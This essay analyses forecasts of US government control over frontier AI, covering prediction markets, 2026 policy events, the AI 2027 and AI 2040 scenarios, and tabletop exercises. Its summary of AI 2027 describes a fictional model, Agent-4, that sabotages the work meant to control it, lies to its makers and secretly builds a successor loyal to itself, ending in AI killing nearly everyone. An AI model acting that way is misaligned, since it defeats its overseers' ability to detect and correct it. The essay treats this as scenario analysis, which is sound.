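Eight of the 11 participants raised their overall estimate after seeing the historical data, but mostly by small amounts. Participants' initial estimates explained about 90 per cent of the variation in their final ones. They were also no more certain after three hours of evidence and argument, as the average width of their confidence intervals went from 48.9 to 50.1 percentage points.

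The two participants with the lowest estimates became less sure of them. One participant's range widened from 2–16 to 0–35 per cent, and the other's from 0–25 to 1–40 per cent.

The participants had only three hours to change one another's minds. They also disagreed about questions that no one could settle by looking up facts, such as how frightened a future president will be and whether AI will advance faster than Congress can act. Anderson-Samways and Delaney conclude that policymakers should prepare for both a government-led project and a private one, for example by protecting model weights, which would help in either case. That conclusion holds even if the true chance of government control is 20 or 50 per cent.

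### What forecasting sites and betting markets estimate

Several websites publish estimates on related questions. Metaculus users submit probabilities without betting, Manifold users bet play money, and Kalshi users bet real money. A Kalshi contract pays a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 40 cents implies a chance of about 40 per cent. The figures below may have changed since they were recorded.

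| Event | Site | Date | Estimate | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government takes control of a US AI company or project before 2029 | Metaculus | October 2025 | 20% | 82 forecasters |
| The government takes operational control of a private AI company or project before 2030 | Kalshi | March 2026; later that spring | 37%; 40% | 419 contracts |
| The government nationalizes a top US AI lab by 2030 | Manifold | Early 2025; June 2026 | 42%; 65% | 39 forecasters in June 2026 |
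| "Soft nationalization" of any frontier company before 2030 | Manifold | Mid-2025; June 2026 | 78%; 79% | 12 forecasters in June 2026 |
| "Hard nationalization" of any frontier company before 2030 | Manifold | Mid-2025 | 47% | 8 traders |
| The government owns or controls a major AI lab before 2029 | Manifold | September 2025 | 23% | 9 traders |
| The government functionally controls Anthropic by the end of 2027 | Manifold | Spring 2026 | 14% | 4 traders |

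The 20 per cent comes from Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025). That estimate had the most participants of any in the table but predates the events of 2026. PredictMarketCap's *Will the US government take control of any AI company or project* gives the Kalshi price for 18 March and the market's rule, which requires "operational control" of a private AI company or project. Octagon AI, a site that analyses betting markets, recorded the later price and the 419 contracts. Those contracts could pay out no more than $419 in total, so it matters little that the bets used real money.

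The 65 per cent comes from CoinRithm's *Will a top US AI lab be nationalized by 2030?*, a copy of the Manifold market. It's hard to reconcile with Kalshi's 40 per cent, because nationalizing a leading laboratory would normally mean taking operational control of it, so nationalization shouldn't be more likely than operational control. Timing may explain part of the difference, since the Manifold market runs a year longer and its price dates from after the June export order. The rest probably reflects different groups of traders and loosely worded questions.

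None of these questions matches the workshop's. A government that took over a second-rate developer would satisfy Kalshi's rule without building the first AIR-10. A related Manifold question about the first nationalization of an AI lab excludes relationships like those between the government and its military contractors, so a contractor project, which accounts for nine of the workshop's 34 points, would probably not count. The closest match, which Anderson-Samways and Delaney cite, is a 2025 Metaculus forecast of who will first develop "transformative AI". It gave a government project a 13 per cent chance, well under half the workshop's figure.

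### How prices moved in 2026

The Kalshi price fell from 43 to 34 per cent on 16 April and returned to 43 per cent two days later. Octagon AI found no news to explain either move, but the market is so thinly traded that a few small bets can move the price that much.

Forecasts of government shareholdings in AI companies reacted most clearly to news. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that President Trump told reporters on 5 June that a public partnership with AI companies "would be a beautiful thing". Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a one-time 50 per cent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. Prediction Hunt's *OpenAI Government Stake Hits 64% After Trump-Sanders-Altman Convergence* reports that the odds of a government stake in OpenAI before 2027 rose by 46 points to 64 per cent. Octagon AI, however, reports that the price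 rose from 24 to 44 per cent on 10 June, after OpenAI had also filed confidentially for a stock market listing. Either the price swung sharply within a week or the two sites were following different markets.

Traders seem to have taken the president's remarks too literally. On 1 November, *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes* (Kyrylenko, 2026) still described stakes as something Trump was considering. A stake also need not bring control. For example, the government agreed to vote its Intel shares with the company's board on most matters.

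A developer's financial trouble could bring the government in without any security scare, though workshop participants didn't include this among their reasons. In August, Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) argued that private, for-profit companies may be the wrong way to develop AI. The workshop's definition would count a failing developer as a government laboratory if the government bought most of it and it then built AIR-10 from start to finish. Three participants thought the political climate ruled out nationalization, but that reason looks weaker after a year in which both Trump and Sanders talked about public ownership. Still, a bailout that left managers in charge might give the government no say over training.

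Manifold's estimate of the chance that a top laboratory would be nationalized rose from 42 to 65 per cent between two readings, one before the June export order and one after. The rise is larger than those figures suggest, because if the yearly risk had stayed the same, the passing of time should have lowered the estimate to about 34 per cent. But the readings are more than a year apart, so the rise can't all be attributed to the order. The "soft nationalization" estimate hardly moved, according to CoinRithm's *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized*.

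The Motley Fool's *Will Trump Nationalize SpaceX?* reported in July that the odds of the government nationalizing SpaceX, which owns xAI, by January 2027 had dropped to about 4 per cent from 11 per cent in August 2025. The passing of time is enough to explain the drop, even if traders were just as worried about nationalization, because at a constant monthly risk, an 11 per cent chance over about 17 months becomes 4 per cent over the last six.

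Events that don't involve governments can also move these markets. Manifold's market *Will the US government take control of OpenAI or its major technologies* rose 15 points when Aschenbrenner published his essay *Situational Awareness* in 2024, and stood at 37 per cent late that year. A well-argued essay can be good evidence, but forecasters who have read the same essay aren't independent of each other.

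### Whether the June 2026 measures would count

The June measures would fall short of most definitions of control, though the export order comes close to two of them.

| Definition | Voluntary review (2 June) | Export order on Anthropic (12 June) |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop: government-led project | No | No |
| Kalshi: operational control | No | Probably not |
| Manifold: hard nationalization | No | No |
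| Manifold: soft nationalization | No | No, but it may meet one of two required conditions |
| Manifold: functional control of Anthropic | No | Arguably yes |

Neither the review nor the export ban let the government decide when training starts or stops, or gave it a model to deploy as it liked. The review gives testers only temporary access. Anthropic's managers kept running the company throughout the export ban, so it is hard to call the ban "operational control".

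Manifold's *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* has the most detailed rules. Hard nationalization means majority ownership with voting rights, or comprehensive control, such as turning the staff into federal employees and classifying all their research. Soft nationalization requires the government to meet at least one condition in two of three categories:

- **Management:** permanent government liaisons with broad authority, two or more board seats, or approval of executives.
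- **Operations:** measures such as federal licences for large training runs or prior approval of any foreign customer.
- **Finance:** shares with a veto, more than 25 per cent of the voting shares, or a cap on private profits.

For 18 days, Anthropic needed a licence before it could give foreigners access to Fable 5. That looks like prior approval of foreign customers, although a strict judge could object that foreigners could still use the company's older models. The government met no condition in the other two categories. If it had also held a "golden share" like the one it has in US Steel, the June order might have completed a soft nationalization while Anthropic still decided what to train. An estimate of 79 per cent for soft nationalization is therefore consistent with one of 34 per cent for a government-led project. Metaculus' *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan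 1st 2030?* (2024) gave a similar 75 per cent in October 2025, but it had only three forecasters.

Manifold's *Will the US government functionally seize control of Anthropic by EOY2027?* has the loosest rule. It covers the power to override the company's leaders on "core business decisions, development, or deployment of AI models". The government did override them on deployment on 12 June. Read literally, the rule would also cover an ordinary regulator that bans a product, but its examples, which include nationalization and court-ordered receivership, suggest that the author meant something more drastic.

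### Aschenbrenner's prediction so far

Aschenbrenner expected "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028, a deadline that has not yet passed. His threshold for AGI was close to AIR-10, since he described a system that could fit a decade of progress in AI methods into less than a year. But his prediction is easier to satisfy than the condition in the workshop's question. If the government started a serious project in 2028 and a private company reached AIR-10 first, he would be right even though the answer to the workshop's question would be no.

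He was right that officials would come to see frontier models as a security matter, and that policy could change abruptly. Within ten days, the administration went from disclaiming mandatory licences to imposing an export ban. But Washington has intervened in a different way from the one he described, acting as a regulator and a demanding customer while letting private companies keep training their own models.

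The prediction's phrase "some form" is vague enough that a generous judge might count the Genesis Mission. But the Genesis Mission is a small scientific programme that relies on private companies' frontier models, and if it counts, almost nothing could prove the prediction wrong.

Scoring him properly would also require a probability, which his prediction doesn't include. One common method squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower scores are better. A 90 per cent forecast that a project would happen would score 0.01 if it did and 0.81 if it didn't, while a 30 per cent forecast would score 0.49 or 0.09.

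The lack of a project in December 2026 is only weak evidence against his forecast, because he expected one later and thought a shock would bring it about. If there were still no project by late 2027, that would be stronger evidence. A project would need money from Congress, cleared staff and a secure site. Dean estimates that even a top-priority effort would take about a year to reach the highest security level, which would leave little time to spare before the end of 2028.

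## How models of AI progress handle government action

The question at the 2025 workshop was who would build AIR-10. Most forecasters try to predict when such a milestone will arrive, which depends partly on what governments do. Forecasters have dealt with government action in four ways.

| Approach | How government action enters | What the reader gets |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | The forecaster ignores it or assumes no deliberate slowdown | A date or a range of dates |
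| Multiply | The forecaster adds a probability that regulation or war derails progress | The chance of reaching a milestone by a deadline |
| Branch | Writers choose what governments do and follow the consequences | Two or more stories |
| Play | People take the parts of officials and companies | A record of what the players did |

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has used all of these except multiplication.

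### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

Neither Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model of AI progress nor Tom Davidson's 2023 model includes a government that becomes alarmed by AI and slows its development. Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used comparisons with the human brain in her report on "biological anchors" to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI model. She then estimated when a developer could afford that computation, given cheaper chips, better algorithms and bigger budgets, and got a median of about 2050. In the model by Davidson, her colleague, AI takes over more and more of AI research and so speeds up its own development. Investors also "wake up" and spend more once AI impresses them, so the only reaction to AI's capabilities in his model is one that speeds up progress.

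The AI Futures Project's model is similar. It estimates when a company will have an "automated coder", an AI that the company would rather keep than its human software engineers, and then simulates how AI speeds up later research. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes three kinds of evidence for that date: the length of the coding tasks AI can finish, how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies, and revenue. None of these directly measures government policy, but policy can distort them. If a government took a developer's best product off the market, revenue would fall, and a forecaster relying on revenue would conclude that AI was advancing more slowly, even if the company's internal research continued at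 the same pace.

The forecasts changed sharply in November. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, states that Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year on a combined test score, but had gained about 29 since October 2025, or 1.9 times as many. METR's 95 per cent interval for that ratio was 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80 per cent of the extra speed by October 2026. It also concluded that faster growth in training compute couldn't explain the change, but the public version of its report omits the evidence.

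Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would make progress roughly 1.7 times as fast as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use that figure in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* and say it surprised them. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November. They then estimated when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive, which roughly means AI good enough that a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI.

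| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The project's full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up of software research per point of test score | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
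| Extending what staff say about their own productivity | Mid-2028 |

All the forecasters now think this milestone will probably come in 2027. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The dates in the table differ because the methods treat research differently. The forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", so none of the spread comes from uncertainty about governments.

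A forecast that assumes no deliberate, substantial slowdown doesn't make clear which government actions it excludes. An international pause would clearly break the assumption, but strict security rules that slowed a developer's research by a fifth would be a substantial slowdown without being a deliberate one. A reader who wants an unconditional forecast has to estimate how likely a deliberate slowdown is and how much it would reduce the chance of the milestone. Suppose the chance of a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027 is 65 per cent without a deliberate slowdown and 15 per cent with one, and the chance of such a slowdown before then is 30 per cent. The overall chance is then 50 per cent.

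Forecasts based on trends also rely on the political assumption that governments will keep treating AI much as they have so far, because spending and chip supply since 2022 already reflect export controls, tax breaks and quick permits for data centres.

### Multiplying in the chance of derailment

In the 2023 paper *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders assigned government action its own probability. They listed ten steps that would all have to succeed and multiplied their probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

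| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour for each human-equivalent | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Companies massively expand chip and power production | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
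| War doesn't derail it | 70% |
| A pandemic doesn't derail it | 90% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail it | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.4 per cent. The chance that all five technical steps succeed is about 1.1 per cent, and the chance of avoiding all five kinds of derailment is 38 per cent. The technical estimates look far too low at the end of 2026, but the derailment estimates can still be combined with a more optimistic technical forecast. They imply a 49 per cent chance that neither regulation nor war stops progress, so government action matters about as much to the forecast as whether anyone can find the algorithms.

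Multiplying probabilities usefully forces a forecaster to put a number on regulation, but it treats regulation as either derailing AI or not. A two-year halt that ended in 2032 would not count as derailment if developers still met the 2043 deadline, so a forecaster can't reuse the 70 per cent estimate for a different deadline. A six-month delay could determine whether developers reach a milestone on time if it is only a year away.

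A factor below one can't represent a government that speeds AI up, either. State money for power stations would have to go into the estimate for chips and power, where a reader wouldn't notice it. The conditional probabilities are also hard to imagine. The sixth step assumes that cheap robots and AI workers are about to spread through the economy. Voters and generals would be most alarmed at that point, so 70 per cent may be too high for that world, even if it is right for the world of 2023.

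### What the government does in AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* as a story instead. They started from the present, repeatedly asked what would happen next, and rewrote the scenario until they found it plausible. In it, a fictional US company, OpenBrain, uses its own models to speed up its research and competes with a Chinese company, DeepCent. The table lists the US government's actions alongside the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress relative to its speed without AI.

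| Date in the story | Research speed | US government action |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | 1.5 to 2 times | The Pentagon quietly hires OpenBrain for cyber work, data analysis and research |
| February 2027 | 3 times | The president rejects nationalization but adds security terms to the contract |
| May 2027 | At least 4 times | Everyone working on OpenBrain's models needs a security clearance within two months |
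| August 2027 | 25 times | Officials tighten chip controls, wiretap OpenBrain's staff, and draw up plans to seize other companies' data centres and attack Chinese ones |
| October 2027 | About 50 times | Officials join company leaders on an Oversight Committee |

The government responds at every stage but falls further behind. It gains a formal say in OpenBrain's decisions only when the company is making a year's algorithmic progress every week. OpenBrain's project wouldn't count as government-led under the 2025 workshop's definition, because research passes ten times its normal speed between March and August, before officials control any training run.

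Model theft drives much of the plot of AI 2027. OpenBrain starts 2026 at SL2 on RAND's security scale, which stops ordinary hackers, and reaches SL3 by the middle of the year. Chinese intelligence thinks it can steal the weights, but perhaps only once, since OpenBrain would notice and improve its security. China's leaders therefore have to choose between stealing the current model and waiting for a better one that may be harder to reach. They wait, and in February 2027 China steals Agent-2, which triples the speed of research.

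The White House puts military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team and orders cyberattacks on DeepCent. The attacks do little damage, because China has already moved 40 per cent of its AI compute to an isolated site beside a nuclear power station. OpenBrain also closes most of its fast outside connections, so that copying its next model would take a thief more than three months. Kokotajlo and colleagues think this would slow research only slightly. Ideas still leak, because a spy inside the company keeps sending algorithmic secrets to Beijing until the August wiretaps.

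Even after stealing Agent-2, DeepCent moves at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has fewer chips. It is six months behind in mid-2026 and two months behind by August 2027. But at 25 times the normal speed, two months covers about four years of ordinary algorithmic progress, so the gap in capability can grow even as the gap in time shrinks. Officials in the story focus mostly on the two-month gap, and it becomes the main argument against stopping when OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, shows signs of sabotaging the work meant to keep it under control.

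### Two endings from one vote

*AI 2027* splits into two endings in October 2027, after a whistleblower tells *The New York Times* about an AI system called Agent-4. The Oversight Committee votes six to four in both endings, to keep using Agent-4 in one and to slow down in the other.

In the race ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4. The company makes quick fixes, and Agent-4 secretly designs a successor loyal to Agent-4. In November, China's leader offers large concessions in return for a pause, but the president refuses because the United States is winning. American and Chinese AI systems later negotiate a sham peace on their own terms, and in 2030 the resulting AI kills nearly everyone.

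In the slowdown ending, the committee brings in dozens of outside researchers, who find that Agent-4 has been lying. OpenBrain shuts it down and builds Safer-1, whose reasoning people can read. Safer-1 multiplies the speed of research by 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4, and OpenBrain loses its lead. The president then uses the Defense Production Act to close the five trailing US projects and sell most of their chips to OpenBrain, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20 to 50 per cent. American cyberattacks, together with the precautions China takes against them, slow DeepCent by 25 per cent and later by 40 per cent. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, about five months later than in the race ending.

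The slowdown is a brief change of direction followed by another race, and the government makes it possible by concentrating chips in one company. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they don't recommend this path. The plan also depends on the leaders of the other companies agreeing not to sue and accepting nominal payments for their computing power. Anthropic's conduct in 2026 suggests that some might refuse.

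Two branches also can't show how likely either one is. A committee that splits six to four could have gone the other way, but presenting both outcomes doesn't make them equally likely. The branches also omit many other paths, such as an early nationalization or a court order that stops the government. For policy planning, a wider range of scenarios can be more useful than two detailed ones. CFG's *The future of AI* offers five, from a new "AI winter" to an intelligence explosion, so that officials can test a policy against each.

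### The 2026 assumptions against events

| AI 2027's assumption for 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| The best Chinese models are about six months behind | Epoch AI's average gap since 2023 is seven months |
| China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI compute, equal to 3 million H100 chips | ChinaTalk estimates about 14 per cent, equal to 2.8 million |
| Beijing begins to merge its developers' research | They remain separate companies, and several publish their weights |
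| The leading developer improves its security from SL2 to SL3 | One estimate puts developers broadly at SL3, despite several lapses in the spring |
| The Pentagon quietly begins to hire the leading developer late in the year | Large contracts began in mid-2025, and the Pentagon publicly blacklisted Anthropic |
| OpenBrain releases new models without interference | Washington delayed one release and took two models offline |

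In AI 2027, Kokotajlo and colleagues forecast quantities better than politics. They expected the US government to be a slow and friendly customer through 2026, but it was more active and less consistent. It fought Anthropic, a leading developer, in court while relying on the company for cyber defence. It also licensed large chip sales to China when the scenario has chip controls holding China back. The scenario dismisses the courts as too slow or too deferential to stop a leading company. In the Anthropic dispute, one court blocked most of the sanctions within weeks, while another deferred to the Pentagon.

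In *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, generously credits the scenario with predicting "something like" the fight over Anthropic's Fable. In the scenario, officials take control because a secret internal model may be deceiving its makers, whereas real officials acted in June 2026 because the public might get past a product's safeguards. The scenario came closer on one detail, that British testers never see OpenBrain's best models. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the British institute.

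The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page makes the more general forecast that major government intervention is unlikely before anyone builds an automated research engineer. This was wrong if "major" includes restrictions on deployment, since the June order cut off customers around the world. If "major" means slowing research, the forecast has held up so far, because the order probably delayed Anthropic's researchers very little.

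In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that quantitative measures were moving at about 65 per cent of the pace the scenario predicted. They raised this estimate to about 75 per cent in July. In November the project's forecasters calculated that AI's acceleration of research was five months ahead of the scenario's schedule. The two results are compatible because the first grades many measures of the industry, while the second concerns one effect at one company. But the second depends heavily on METR's guess about how much of the acceleration came from AI. The scenario places the theft of Agent-2 in February 2027, so nobody can grade that prediction yet. The forecasters still expect China to be able to steal the recipe for a superhuman researcher, and maybe the weights too.

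### Plan A

In July 2026 the project published *AI 2040*, a scenario subtitled "Plan A" because it is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. It would have arrived in 2030 if they had done nothing.

The plan in *AI 2040* begins after several shocks like Mythos convince Washington that events are getting out of control. The United States and China then agree on what Axios' *First look* (2026) calls a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries improve their models gradually under inspection. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. This is nearly the opposite of the slowdown ending in *AI 2027*, which concentrates chips and secrets in one American company. Public research leaves little to steal and no narrow lead to defend, which weakens the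 argument about being two months ahead. The two countries also accept "mutually assured compute destruction", which, as its name suggests, would leave each able to destroy the other's chips if the deal collapsed.

The slowdown is relative to what would otherwise have happened. In the plan's economic model, the world economy still grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, or about 70 per cent a year.

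A government could accept the argument for Plan A and still prefer something else. One reader of the announcement asked why the scenario has no branch in which the US government takes over the AI companies, since an unpopular industry is an easy target in an election. The question is fair because some forecasters take nationalization seriously. Plan A is premised on a frightened government that thinks superintelligence is near, as are most predictions of a takeover.

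One Astral Codex Ten reader asked who would control the speed of AI under such a deal, and what would stop them from abusing the power. Another, who doubts that AI will transform the economy soon, promised to support some kind of international agreement if AI pushed growth above 10 per cent a year, put more than 20 per cent of people out of work, or posed a proven security threat far beyond Mythos. People who disagree about the future can accept fixed triggers like these in advance, but the economic ones could be met much too late. In AI 2027, unemployment has risen by only one percentage point by the time Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, because OpenBrain uses its best models internally. Triggers based on the speed of AI research would give earlier warning, but governments would need access to company data like METR's.

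### Games with human players

In a tabletop exercise, someone plays the president and has to react to moves nobody planned, whereas the writer of a scenario decides in advance what the president will do. The AI Futures Project has run more than 30 rounds of an exercise it developed, each lasting four hours with 8 to 14 people. Players have included researchers from the leading developers, congressional staff and journalists. The game begins in the scenario's April 2027, when a US company has a superhuman coder and China has already stolen model weights.

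Most rounds of the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise end with someone building superintelligence, according to the group. Sometimes governments hardly react and the leading company ends up with the power. Cyberattacks happen in every round. China invades Taiwan in some rounds, and a third world war breaks out in a few rounds.

The starting point limits what these results can show. A game that begins after the theft can't be used to estimate how likely the theft is, and one that begins with a superhuman coder omits the earlier years when a government might have acted calmly. Most rounds probably reach superintelligence partly because they start so close to it. The regular cyberattacks are more informative because players could have chosen to do something else, though players in a four-hour game don't face the real consequences of attacking a rival's data centre.

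In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game that grew out of academic work on AI futures, players represent governments and technology companies as AI develops. A 2024 paper by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and two colleagues draws on the facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. In these games, AI races tended to destabilise the simulated world. Players often reached international agreements, which then came under strain, and unexpected crises could change the course of AI development. National and corporate interests were hard to reconcile, and cybersecurity was critical.

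Both sets of games suggest that state responses cluster around shocks and that security affects what every player can do. The games differ more on cooperation, which seems to come up more often in Intelligence Rising, perhaps because its players have more time before the decisive moment. These findings are facilitators' impressions and should not be turned into percentages. Games are better at revealing moves that a forecaster overlooked. An analyst whose model omits cyberattacks should probably add them after watching 30 rounds that all included them.

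### Why a median can hide the risk of intervention

Most published forecasts lead with a median, the date by which the milestone has a 50% chance of having been reached. The median can stay the same even when the risk of government action changes a great deal.

Suppose a milestone is exactly 24 months away at full speed, and there is a 40 per cent chance that a government measure halves the pace after 12 months. If that happens, the remaining 12 months of work take 24, and the milestone arrives after 36 months. The mean arrival time is 0.6 × 24 + 0.4 × 36 = 28.8 months. The median is still 24 months, because the milestone arrives then in 60 per cent of cases.

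If the measure instead raises the pace by a quarter, the last 12 months of work take 12 ÷ 1.25 = 9.6 months, so the milestone arrives after 21.6 months. The mean falls to about 23 months, and the median doesn't change.

| What may happen after 12 months | Mean (months) | Median (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.0 | 24 |
| 40% chance that the pace halves | 28.8 | 24 |
| 40% chance that the pace rises by a quarter | 23.0 | 24 |
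| 40% chance of halving, 40% chance of a rise | 27.8 | 24 |

In the last row, there is an 80 per cent chance that a government changes the date, but the median does not reflect this. The median can also change sharply when the outlook has barely changed. If the chance of halving rises from 49 to 51 per cent, the median rises from 24 to 36 months.

These jumps come from assuming everyone knows the full-speed date exactly. In a more realistic version, that date is equally likely to fall anywhere between 12 and 36 months from now. The table compares this forecast with one that adds the same 40 per cent chance of halving after month 12.

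| | Full speed | With a 40% chance of halving |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 24 months | 27 months |
| Chance of arrival within 24 months | 50% | 40% |
| Chance of arrival within 36 months | 100% | 80% |
| Date with a 90% chance of arrival | 34 months | 48 months |

The median now moves by three months, while the date by which arrival is 90 per cent likely moves by more than fourteen months. Somebody who plans around the median would hardly notice the risk of intervention, but investors financing a data centre over four years should care a great deal about it, as should a safety researcher who wants to know how much time there might be. A forecaster can show the risk by publishing the whole range, or by giving separate forecasts with and without intervention and the chance of each.

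### Capability and policy move together

The example assumed a 40 per cent chance of government action, regardless of how fast AI was advancing, but real governments react to what AI can do. Mythos led to the June review, and the summer's break-ins led to demands for incident reports. A forecaster who treats the timing of AI advances and government policy as independent will therefore misjudge both.

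Suppose two worlds are equally likely. At full speed, the milestone is 18 months away in the fast world and 42 months away in the slow one. A measure taken after 12 months would halve the pace, adding 6 months in the fast world and 30 in the slow one. The overall chance of the measure is 40 per cent in both columns of the table, but in the second column fast progress makes the measure much more likely.

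| | Same chance in both worlds | Chance depends on progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the measure in the fast world | 40% | 70% |
| Chance of the measure in the slow world | 40% | 10% |
| Average delay | 7.2 months | 3.6 months |
| Chance of arrival within 18 months | 30% | 15% |

Governments that react to capability halve the chance of the earliest arrival, but they add only half as much time on average because they act mostly where little work is left to slow down. This favours slow, dull preparation, such as building verification tools, over waiting for an alarm. Delay reduces the added time further, and Leicht and Singer (2026) observe in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that most institutions, including governments, can't keep up with AI. If the government in the fast world acted after 15 months instead of 12, its measure would add three months instead of six.

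The same link makes conditional forecasts ambiguous. "If no government slows AI down" can mean that a slowdown is ruled out and everything else stays the same. In the example, the average arrival is then 30 months away. It can also refer only to the cases in which no government happened to act. In most of those, AI advanced slowly and nobody was alarmed, so the average is 36 months. The November forecast seems to use the first meaning, because its methods extend technical trends. A reader who assumes the second will misread it, because a year of government inaction would be some evidence that AI had advanced more slowly than expected.

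### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Governments also react to predictions. In their introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox say that millions of people read AI 2027, including Vice President JD Vance. Nine days after the November update, Nextgov, a trade publication for US government technology staff, reported the shorter timelines in Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026).

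Chinese readers learned of the update within two days. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* says that a Chinese article on AI 2027 appeared less than a day after the report's publication in April 2025, but that the article's summary left out everything about China. Its readers would have learned that superintelligence might come in 2027, but not that the forecasters expected Beijing to steal an American model. Officials can read the original, so this kind of editing probably affects public opinion more than policy.

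A forecast can help cause what it describes. An official who reads that China will soon steal the best American model may tighten security, strike first in cyberspace or demand a national project. An official who reads that a rival is two months behind may refuse to pause. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team that sees a close rival cuts its precautions. A published forecast can create the impression of a close rival even if the forecast is inaccurate.

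A forecast can also prevent what it describes, and the AI Futures Project wants its forecasts to do so. Its November update called for an immediate pause or substantial slowing of frontier development, followed by an international agreement. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, also called for a pause and warned that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz adds that many people remain sceptical. Forecasters who campaign for a policy have an incentive to choose alarming numbers. The project's record gives some reassurance, because in February it published a grading that made its own scenario look too fast.

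It is hard to prove that any forecast changed policy. Pressure for a slowdown was growing before the November update. In September the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made commitments towards a slowdown, which the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) assesses. Fear of catastrophe had also put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between President Trump and President Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Forecasts may have contributed to both, but so did a summer of break-ins. After the vice-president read AI 2027, the US administration spent most of the following year removing rules on AI.

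This makes the November forecast difficult to score. Suppose governments impose a pause in early 2027 and no superhuman researcher appears that year. The forecast's condition will have failed, so the outcome won't show whether it was right. The forecasters could say that their warning worked, while sceptics could say that nothing was going to happen anyway. METR-style measurements up to the pause would be the best evidence left, because they could show whether research was still speeding up at that point.
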